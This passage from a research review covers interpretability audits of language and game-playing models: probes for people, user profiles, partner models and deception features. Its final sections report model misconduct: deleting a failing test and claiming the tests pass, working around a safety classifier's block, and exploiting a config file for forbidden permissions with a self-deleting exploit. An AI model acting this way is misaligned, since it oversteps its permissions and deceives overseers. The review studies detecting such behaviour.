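A probe that always guessed the average year would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The probe for Llama-2-7B scored 0.79 and the one for Llama-2-70B scored 0.83. Probes with a hidden layer scored hardly any higher, which suggests that the information lies along a direction. The researchers also trained a probe on people from all centuries but one and tested it on the missing century. Its predictions were almost as good, so the probe was not learning a separate answer for each century.

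But names carry dates themselves. "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval, and "Carl Sagan" does not. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a predictor on nothing but the short runs of letters in each name, without any language model, and it scored 0.60. Garg treats this as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

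For Llama-2-70B this is (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 58%, and for Llama-2-7B it is 46%. These models seem to encode some information about when people died, but much less than you would conclude from the raw scores.

The floor set by spelling alone is particularly important for a model trained without text about people. Such a model still has to keep some information about the spelling of its input, and the probe would learn in training how spellings relate to dates. The probe could therefore score around 0.6 even if the model had never encountered any of the people on the list. An auditor should choose facts that cannot be guessed from a name. When Garg repeated the test on release dates of songs, films and books, spelling alone scored only 0.16, while Llama-2-70B's probe scored 0.89. The lower floor may be due to the test set, which contained only creators absent from the training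 set.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched language models for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one name across many prompts, which they called entity cells. They intervened on single neurons to test whether a model uses them to recall facts about a name. Their list of 200 names included countries and cities as well as famous people. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates were in the first six layers. This fits *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), which found that a linear classifier could distinguish named entities almost perfectly from early-layer activations.

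The researchers tested the cells in two ways. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 0.12, where 1 is normal recall, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells on the list, 131 had this kind of specific effect. The researchers then replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated the cell for the missing name. A correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions, compared with 2% when they activated the wrong cell. The 63% figure covers only questions the model could answer when given the name, and it is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the activation strength separately for each name.

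The same cell also responded to most misspellings of "Barack Obama", so it is unlikely to be detecting a particular string of letters. But the results for the other six models were weaker, so an auditor can't assume that a model with knowledge of Obama will have an Obama cell.

### Known and unknown names

A model can also represent whether it knows a name at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activation at the last token of each name into features, and scored every feature by

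separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They ranked each feature by its worst score among the four kinds of name, to find features that worked for all of them. The best "known" feature is active for "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James". The best "unknown" feature is active for "Michael Joordan" and for "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist.

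Steering showed that the features affect behaviour. The researchers asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction, the model refused to answer almost every time. Adding this direction could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in larger models. The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing the attention that later heads pay to the name, and those heads normally retrieve the facts.

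These features track familiarity rather than people specifically, since they work equally well for films and cities. A model trained only on chemistry might well develop one that separates real compounds from invented ones. But the method could still help an auditor check thousands of names quickly. If a science-only model's "known" feature were active for footballers and film stars, its training data must have contained text about them.

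Scientists' names would be harder to interpret. Newton, Kelvin and Curie are also units of measurement, and a model could recall several facts about Newton's laws without knowing anything about his life, so a "known" signal for Newton might not reflect any knowledge of the man. The absence of a signal is also ambiguous, because Ferrando and colleagues left out names the model knew only a little about, and those names would matter most if a few pages had got through a filter.

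Much larger models also have features for individuals. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for famous people in Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the model's features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images.

### Profiles of the user

A model learns facts about Michael Jordan in training, but it has to build a profile of the user from the conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such profiles in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had no real conversations labelled with users' details, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

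"Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI" trained two kinds of linear probe on the residual stream. The reading probe used the activation at the last token of a sentence added to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on). The control probe used the activation at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replies. The paper then steered the model along each probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 had to work out which of two answers was steered towards, say, "older adult" and which towards "adolescent".

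Garg later trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, again without a language model, to test how much of the probes' accuracy the users' wording could explain.

| Attribute | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Steering success (control probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender (two groups) | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
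| Education (three levels) | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status (three levels) | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The classifier matched the reading probes to within two points and beat every control probe, so the probes' accuracy is almost no evidence of a user model. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were detecting more than the text itself, because their accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But accuracy can rise with depth even when all the information is in the input, as it did in ResNet-50. Garg also found that a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations did worse on Llama's, falling to 76% for gender, so some of the cues came from the writing style of the model playing the user. Garg notes that Llama may still have a user model, but these conversations can't establish that it does.

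The results with real people are not much more convincing. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates and tested it with 19 people. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had a degree, 11 were women and, as far as the reported ages show, all were between 18 and 64. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right about 86% of the time.

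Steering is stronger evidence. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and stated that there weren't any. When a participant did the same, a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days. The dashboard also wrongly showed one man as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. These cases suggest that the probes found something that affects the model's answers, but it's less clear that this is a representation of a person. A direction for "cheap" or "budget" could have the same effect on travel advice, even if the model doesn't represent anyone as poor.

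Later work extends the method to more attributes and models. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compressed the activations of three open models into a smaller "user vector". Probes on this vector predicted 13 attributes almost as well as probes on the full activations. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), simulated users stated their group at the start of a conversation, and the researchers checked whether the model still favoured that group at the end. It did so at least 99% of the time for socioeconomic status, but as little as 69% of the time for gender in one model. This mostly tests memory for a stated fact, and a science-only model might retain the temperature of a sample equally well.

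An auditor who ran Chen and colleagues' experiment on a science-only model would therefore probably get high probe scores even if the model had no concept of a user, because any model that reads text retains much of its wording. The scores would be better evidence of such a concept if they came from conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute, but those are hard to produce, since the model has only the wording to go on. Steering could help show whether the model has a concept of a user. If pushing a science-only model along the "age" direction only made its sentences simpler, the direction would probably represent vocabulary. If it also changed the model's examples and advice, that would be a reason to investigate further.

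### Recognising a writer from one text

A model's profile of an author can be specific enough to name them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single anonymous text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. One set of texts was 15,136 peer reviews written in 2020 by 3,342 reviewers for ICML, a machine-learning conference that had never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%.

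The models depend on having seen a person's other writing during training. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how familiar it was with various authors. It identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known, but none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown. These experiments tested only the models' answers, so they don't show how a network stores an author's identity. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) examined the internals of smaller models that could distinguish literary authors using passages of 20 to 50 words. It found that the features that distinguish authors differ from those that distinguish genres, and that authors' styles are easier to characterise than genre styles.

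This is a serious problem for the idea of a model that knows only science, because developers who removed text about people would still be training it on papers written by people. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46% of a sample of new language-processing papers, after the researchers had excluded those that a detector labelled as AI-written. It might be relying on authors' favourite topics as much as on their prose, but a model trained only on papers could learn to use the same clues. Removing the authors' names would stop such a model from naming anyone, but it could still learn which papers have the same author.

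The problem extends beyond prose, since networks trained on chess games can estimate a player's skill from the moves. It is also unclear how much such a profile matters for safety. A model could group papers by author the way it groups minerals by crystal structure, without representing the authors as people who have beliefs and can be deceived. If an auditor found that a model trained only on science could match anonymous papers by author, this would show that its training data carries information about individuals. The auditor would still need the tests for beliefs and intentions to find out whether the model could use that information against those people.

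## Other agents' goals and beliefs in game-playing networks

Language models may have learned about minds from text that people wrote. Most game-playing networks are trained without any text about people, and many without any text at all. They often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If these networks represent what other players want or believe, developers can't prevent a model from representing other minds just by removing text about people from its training data.

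### A network trained to predict other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet that observes other agents but does not act itself. The agents move around an 11-by-11 grid containing walls and coloured objects. Each agent earns most of its reward from one kind of object, and ToMnet has to predict the agent's behaviour without being told which kind.

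ToMnet condenses what it has seen of an agent into two vectors:

character = sum over past episodes of f(episode)

mental state = g(current episode so far, character)

Here f and g are neural networks that ToMnet learns. A third network takes both vectors and the current grid, and predicts the agent's next move, the object the agent will eventually take and the squares it will probably visit.

In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used a character vector with only two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents. The agents separated by preferred object even when the researchers trained ToMnet only to predict the next move, so ToMnet learned to represent goals without any goal labels.

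They then tried a more varied population of agents. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet predicted best with both vectors, but the researchers struggled to see any structure in a character vector of eight numbers. When they added a penalty that limited the information the vector could carry, two of its numbers came to represent the kind of agent and two the preferred object. The vector also separated memoryless agents that followed walls on the left from those that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. An auditor who had only plotted the original vector could easily have concluded that it contained nothing about goals.

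Their false-belief test is a grid version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent sees the blue object it prefers, but has to visit another square before coming back for it. When it reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent sees only two squares in each direction, so it misses a swap that happens further away. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured the effect of the swap as

reduction = (P(turns back, no swap) − P(turns back, swap)) / P(turns back, no swap)

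For example, cutting the probability of turning back from 0.8 to 0.2 would be a 75% reduction. The real agents became much less likely to turn back after a swap they could see, but unseen swaps had no effect. ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every swap, yet it still predicted this pattern, so it must have distinguished the object's current location from whatever was guiding the agent.

ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would have some effect, so its predictions were less sharp than the agents' behaviour. It also made much the same predictions when trained without swaps. One explanation is that it had learned a general rule that objects outside an agent's window hardly affect the agent's next step. That rule is enough for much of the task, but it would apply equally well to a cleaning robot with a short-range sensor.

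In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view would report more false beliefs. This version needed the agents' reports during training, and the researchers doubt that it would scale to the real world.

Later systems put similar components inside agents that act. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the character and mental-state networks to teams. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on labelled intentions, such as a cook's intention to pick up an onion. An auditor would know where to find the model of other agents in these systems, because their designers built it and labelled its outputs. It is harder to know where to look in agents trained only to win or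 cooperate.

### Partners' targets in a navigation task

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks on a flat surface without colliding. At each step, an agent received 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. They trained linear probes on each agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

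At first, the agents had favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore retrained the agents, shuffling the order of the other agents in the input for every episode, which removed most of the preferences.

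In the extended version of the study, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), probes on the first hidden layer were 55% to 80% accurate, improving over the episode. Probes on the 14 input numbers stayed close to 33%. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learn to model each other's intentions.

This baseline is too weak to support that conclusion. The agents had no memory, so everything in the hidden layer came from the 14 input numbers, which didn't include the direction their partners were moving. The probe on the input failed because finding the landmark nearest to an agent requires distances, which a linear probe can't compute from coordinates. By the last step a partner is often visibly on its landmark, yet the probe on the input still does little better than guessing. The hidden layer may only have put distances into a form that a linear probe can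 read.

The researchers suggest that the probes may beat guessing at the first step because each agent tends to go to the closest landmark. A fairer baseline would predict that each agent goes to the nearest landmark. The most useful episodes would be those in which a partner ended up somewhere else, because in those cases the baseline would be wrong and a real model of the partner's plan could still be right.

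The effect on play is also hard to interpret. The researchers paired each agent with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. Agents with standard training covered all three landmarks in 31% of these episodes, and in 55% of episodes with their training partners. For agents trained with shuffling, the figures were 40% and 43%. Shuffling made agents less dependent on familiar partners, but the researchers didn't alter the activations that encoded partners' targets, so we can't tell whether the agents used that information. An agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, which it could work out without representing who is going where.

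### Partners' abilities in a kitchen

Overcooked is a cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used it to test whether agents model a partner's abilities, which no single view of the kitchen reveals. Their agents played with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents could tell the partner which job to do, and earned reward only for soups. Each agent was a recurrent network, which carried a hidden state from one step to the next as a memory.

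The researchers trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed from the hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, because the agent hadn't yet seen its partner do anything. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with the partner. The agents tended to give each partner the job it did faster, and they delivered more soup than agents without memory. The partners in these tests had combinations of speeds that the agents hadn't met in training.

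Two comparison groups help to show where the representation came from. One group of agents had trained with a single partner, and the other had trained with many partners but couldn't assign them jobs. Probes did best on agents that had trained with many partners and could assign them jobs, and considerably worse on agents that couldn't assign jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges when an agent can influence its partner.

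The "only" in the paper's title is too strong, because probe accuracy rose during the episode in all three groups. An agent trained with one partner did not need to tell partners apart, so its probe accuracy roughly estimates how much any recurrent memory picks up about a partner by accident. The difference between its accuracy and that of agents trained with many partners is better evidence of a learned partner model than either accuracy alone.

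Other work on the game tests partner models less directly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) checks whether an agent's prediction of the kitchen's next state gets the partner's movement right. In a cramped kitchen the partner may have only one sensible move, so an agent could predict it without considering the partner's plans. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) limits an agent's view to five by five squares, so the partner is sometimes out of sight, and trains the agent to predict the partner's intention. Its method outperformed the alternatives it was compared with. Hiding the partner is a good way to stop an agent from inferring the goal from the current scene alone, but better play isn't enough to establish what the agent represents.

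### Predicting beliefs for a reward

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained agents to predict each other's beliefs and tested whether this improved their play.

Their game has two landmarks, one of which is the target. A team of "good" agents earns reward for being near the target and for keeping an adversary away from it. As a clue to which landmark is the target, the good agents receive a weighted sum of their distances to it. The adversary receives no clue and must work out the target by watching the good agents.

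Each agent's network contained a layer trained to state the agent's own beliefs, such as which landmark was the target. In some versions, an agent also predicted the beliefs of the others and received a bonus for accuracy:

reward = task reward + λ × (−average error in predicting the others' beliefs)

The number λ sets how much the bonus matters. The table gives the average reward per episode over five training runs.

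| Who earned the bonus | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no agent had a belief layer | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Nobody, but every agent had a belief layer | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side earned the bonus did better, and its opponents did worse. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary because they come from one simple environment. They also report results from the best setting of the training parameters, which favours the versions with an extra parameter to adjust.

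An agent can earn the bonus by predicting others' beliefs better or by acting so that those beliefs become easier to predict. Oguntola and colleagues intended both. But they report rewards but not the accuracy of the belief predictions, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from understanding the opponent. The experiment shows that a developer can give an agent an incentive to track others' beliefs without using any text about people, and that this may help the agent in a game that rewards misleading somebody.

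### An opponent's hidden cards

Card games provide a better baseline than the navigation task because some cards are hidden and a researcher can calculate what the visible ones reveal. *IRumAI* (2026) trained a network to play Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards and draws from a face-down pile or an open one. A linear probe on 256 of the network's activations predicted which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The data came from 6,000 games, and all the positions from a game were in either the training set or the test set.

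The baseline counted cards, giving equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere. The probe's AUROC was 0.744, compared with 0.710 for card counting. The 13 cards that the probe ranked most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3% for the baseline. The paper suggests that the network had learned from which cards the opponent drew and discarded.

The network does seem to learn from its opponent's choices, but this can mean something very simple. If the opponent takes the seven of hearts from the open pile, the card is in their hand until they discard it. A baseline that spreads probability evenly ignores this, so the probe could beat it just because the network stored a public event. A stronger baseline would include every card the opponent had visibly picked up. Any remaining advantage would have to come from inferences such as "they kept the seven, so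 they probably have the eight".

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probed a transformer trained on poker for the rank of a hand, the players' actions and equity, a hand's expected share of the pot. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones. Equity depends on what an opponent might hold, so it reflects the network's own uncertainty about the cards, not the opponent's beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asks language models directly which card an opponent in a three-player poker game most likely holds. A network that outputs only bets can't answer such a question, so probing is the obvious alternative.

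### The skill of a chess player

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers only to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks were not given the rules or a picture of the board. Linear probes on the larger network, which had 50 million parameters, identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained copy. The probes labelled pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black, as in earlier work on a network that plays Othello.

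The games were between people, so the network could also benefit from estimating how good the players were, because strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the untrained network. Much of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the network learning about chess, but the 21-point gap is large.

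To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen built a skill vector from 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, with the same contrastive method that Bortoletto and colleagues used for beliefs. Karvonen then added or subtracted the vector while the network played 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

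| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is the most convincing result, because a network's play is much harder to improve by accident than to worsen. Almost any disturbance can make it play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of its moves were still legal. The network had learned to continue a game in the style of its players, so it apparently treated the random opening moves as the work of weak players and played weakly itself. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of the randomised games as low skill.

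The same figure is a reason to doubt that the direction represents a person's ability. A random process chose those opening moves, yet the network's activations looked as they did for weak human players. The direction may represent something like "the moves in this game are poor", which is a fact about the moves rather than the player. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next move, but it matters to an auditor, because estimating what a particular opponent will fail to notice is much more useful for manipulation than estimating how well a game has gone.

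### The opponent's reply

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, learned from games it played against itself, so its training data contained no human play. It normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search to find out whether it had learned to look ahead internally.

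"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The first and third moves are Leela's, and the second is its opponent's. Leela's transformer has one token for each square of the board, so the researchers could look for information about a future move at the square where the piece would land.

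Their probe predicted the player's third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. They also patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first.

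The squares of the opponent's reply were not as important. Jenner and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and followed lines of play up to the seventh move. Probes could decode information about the opponent's replies, but replacing activations on the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles where a reply had a square of its own. There is therefore no good evidence that the network uses the replies in this form, though it might use them indirectly, in a way that changing one square at a time doesn't reveal.

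Even if later work showed that Leela relies on the opponent's reply, this wouldn't be a model of the opponent's mind. Both players see the whole board in chess, so the opponent can't have a false belief about where a piece is. The version of Leela in these experiments also receives only the current position, so it has no information about who it is playing. At most, it can represent the reply a strong player would make, which depends on the position alone. Cruz is cautious even about calling the behaviour planning, since the experiments can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

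Leela can also find the right move without playing it, so a test of its moves alone can miss solutions that the network has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared in the middle layers and was then replaced by a safer one. The look-ahead still worked there, and probes could still decode the future moves. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

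### A mind or a summary of the scene

A "goal" decoded from a network could be a model of another agent or just a summary of where things are. The table below shows whether the current scene reveals each quantity in these experiments and whether something without a mind could produce the same signal.

| What the probe or network predicted | Does the current scene reveal it? | Something without a mind that could look the same |
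|---|---|---|
| A partner's landmark | Mostly, from distances | A ball rolling towards the nearest hole |
| A partner's speed in the kitchen | No, it takes repeated observation | An oven that heats slowly |
| An opponent's rummy hand | Only in part | Cards from a badly shuffled pack |
| A chess player's skill | No, it takes a record of the moves | A program that moves at random |
| The best reply in chess | Yes | A table of best replies |
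| Where an agent will look for a moved object | No, it depends on what the agent saw | A cleaning robot with an out-of-date map |

ToMnet provides the strongest evidence that a network models the agent rather than just summarizing the scene. Shown the same grid, it predicted different behaviour depending on whether the agent's past suggested that it was blind, had no memory, or had both sight and memory. The swap test goes further, because ToMnet's input showed the object's new location and it still predicted that the agent would go to the old one. The kitchen experiment also provides evidence against a scene summary, since a partner's speed isn't visible at any one moment, and the agents trained under other conditions provide a baseline for that signal. The navigation task and the look-ahead experiments can't separate the two explanations, because everything their probes predicted could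 be worked out from the current position.

None of these experiments rules out the possibilities in the last column. That would require a control in which the other "player" is a mechanism, like the camera in Zaitchik's version of the false-belief task. In the kitchen, a researcher could replace the partner with two conveyor belts of different speeds. If the probe trained on partners worked equally well on the belts, it would have found a representation of how fast jobs get done. This would still be useful to know, but poor evidence that the agent could deceive anyone.

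Hanabi would be a good game for a stricter test. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints, so a partner's beliefs about their own hand regularly differ from what the observer can see. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) says that relatively few reinforcement-learning systems had successfully combined theory of mind with multi-agent decisions. A researcher could train one probe for the partner's actual cards and another for what the partner could infer from the hints. If the researcher then changed the hints but kept the cards fixed, only the second probe's output should change.

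These results imply that, for a model meant to know little about people, the training environment matters as much as the training text. A network trained only to solve equations gains little from tracking anyone, but one trained in a team, with rewards that depend on giving each partner the right job, gains a lot from tracking its partners, even if they are other programs and its training data never mentions a person. Before deciding how thoroughly to search a model for representations of partners, an auditor should find out whether it trained alongside other agents and whether it could influence them.

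## Deception, manipulation and induced false belief as internal concepts

A system that tracks what people believe could use that ability to mislead them, so an auditor may prefer to look for deception itself. Researchers have reported deception features and deception probes in many language models, but they use "deception" to mean four different things.

| What a network might represent | Example input |
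|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | An encyclopedia article about how con artists work |
| A character's induced false belief | While Noor is out, a coworker refills her oat milk carton with almond milk so that she will serve it |
| A statement that the model takes to be false | Asked for a false sentence for a quiz, the model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" |
| The model's own intent to mislead | Asked about its code, the model replies "all the tests pass", having deleted the test that failed |

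The article and the quiz sentence mislead nobody. The reply about the tests is literally true, but it leaves the user with a false belief. A perfect detector for each of the four would respond to the examples like this:

| Detector for | Article | Noor's carton | Quiz sentence | Deleted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | Yes | Probably | No | Possibly |
| A character's induced false belief | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
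| The model's known falsehoods | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model's intent to mislead | No | No | No | Yes |

A topic detector would probably respond to Noor's carton, because features often respond to examples of a concept as well as to discussions of it. A detector for a character's false belief would respond to the deleted test only if the network tracked its user's beliefs the same way it tracks Noor's.

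Real deception detectors are harder to interpret, mainly because researchers usually get their examples by instructing a model to lie. The prompt then mentions lying, the model writes something it takes to be false, and the user in the scenario would be misled. These features occur together, so a probe can score well by learning any of them, just as a probe on BigToM could by learning word cues.

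These differences matter a lot for a model that is meant to know little about people. A model trained only on chemistry might represent falsehood because it has to write wrong answers for multiple-choice exams, and secrecy because it has read about encryption. Neither would require a concept of a mind. A representation of Noor's induced false belief, or an intent to mislead the user, would be much more worrying.

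### Features for secrecy and manipulation

Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responds to text about influence and manipulation, such as advice on getting into people's heads. Another responds to treacherous turns, including complaints about companies that win users over and then fill the service with advertisements. A third responds to characters who bide their time while they plan revenge, and a fourth to secrecy.

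To test what the features do, the researchers clamped them, holding each at a fixed multiple of its highest observed activation. When they clamped the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it would lie to the user and keep a secret.

In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word. The model replied that it had, although a transformer can't delete a word from a conversation. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and replied that it couldn't forget things. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

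These experiments show that the features affect what the model writes, but they are weak evidence about its intentions. Five times a feature's maximum activation is far outside the normal range, and a model trained on a lot of spy fiction would probably write something secretive if pushed that far. The claim to have forgotten might also be ordinary compliance with an odd request. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They weren't surprised to find the features, because the training text must have contained many stories of betrayal. If an auditor found such features in a model supposedly trained only on scientific text, they would therefore mostly be evidence that similar stories had got into its training data.

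Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for a network of such features in the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input, so researchers can trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones. The team used 100 prompts in which the model was given a secret word, such as "xhf2l1jk", and told to keep it hidden, and the user then asked for the word. They labelled an answer non-deceptive if it revealed the word and deceptive otherwise.

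They started from words such as "private" and "confidential" and followed the connections to the model's answer, noting features related to secrecy, concealment and negation. They steered each feature by adding or subtracting five times its normal activation, and kept the 112 that flipped an answer. They then tested the ten most common features together, as well as the two with the most influence on the others, which they labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information".

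| Features steered | Withheld words that the model revealed after subtraction | Revealed words that the model withheld after addition |
|---|---|---|
| The ten most common | 100% | 21% |
| The two most influential | 100% | 17.3% |
| Other pairs from the ten, on average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

Subtraction gives better evidence than addition, because a model is unlikely to produce "xhf2l1jk" by accident, while almost any disturbance could stop it from doing so. Adding the ten features also made the model reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had been keeping the secret, the opposite of the expected effect.

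Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, which seem too low for the number of controls. They compared the ten features with 100 random groups from the rest of their list, and the pair with the 28 other pairs. Based on rank alone, a result that beats all 100 controls has a p-value of about 0.01, and one that beats all 28 has a p-value of about 0.03. Anything lower depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The controls were demanding in one respect, since they also came from the list of features that had already flipped an answer. But without a comparison with unrelated features, we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to secrecy.

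The bigger problem is that Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding information on a user's instructions. A bank clerk who refuses to read out a customer's PIN does much the same thing, and nobody ends up with a false belief. The experiment is good evidence that Qwen3-4B has features that help it keep a secret when told to, but has little to do with misleading anyone.

### Features that are active while a model misbehaves

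A feature is more informative if it is active while the model acts deceptively on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a search for such cases. The researchers picked features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, measured each one's highest activation on transcripts sampled during training, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Other Claude models then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. The same features evidently responded to both deception as a topic and the model's own actions.

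In one of the remaining transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote this plan, even though the text did not mention concealment.

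That still doesn't establish an intent to mislead. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Its output indicated that the model being studied saw its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, with no sign that the model thought this was wrong. Verbalizers can invent details, so their output is only suggestive.

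Anthropic also found two cover-ups, both by early versions of the model. In one, the model exploited a configuration file to get permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the exploit to delete itself afterwards. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the deletion.

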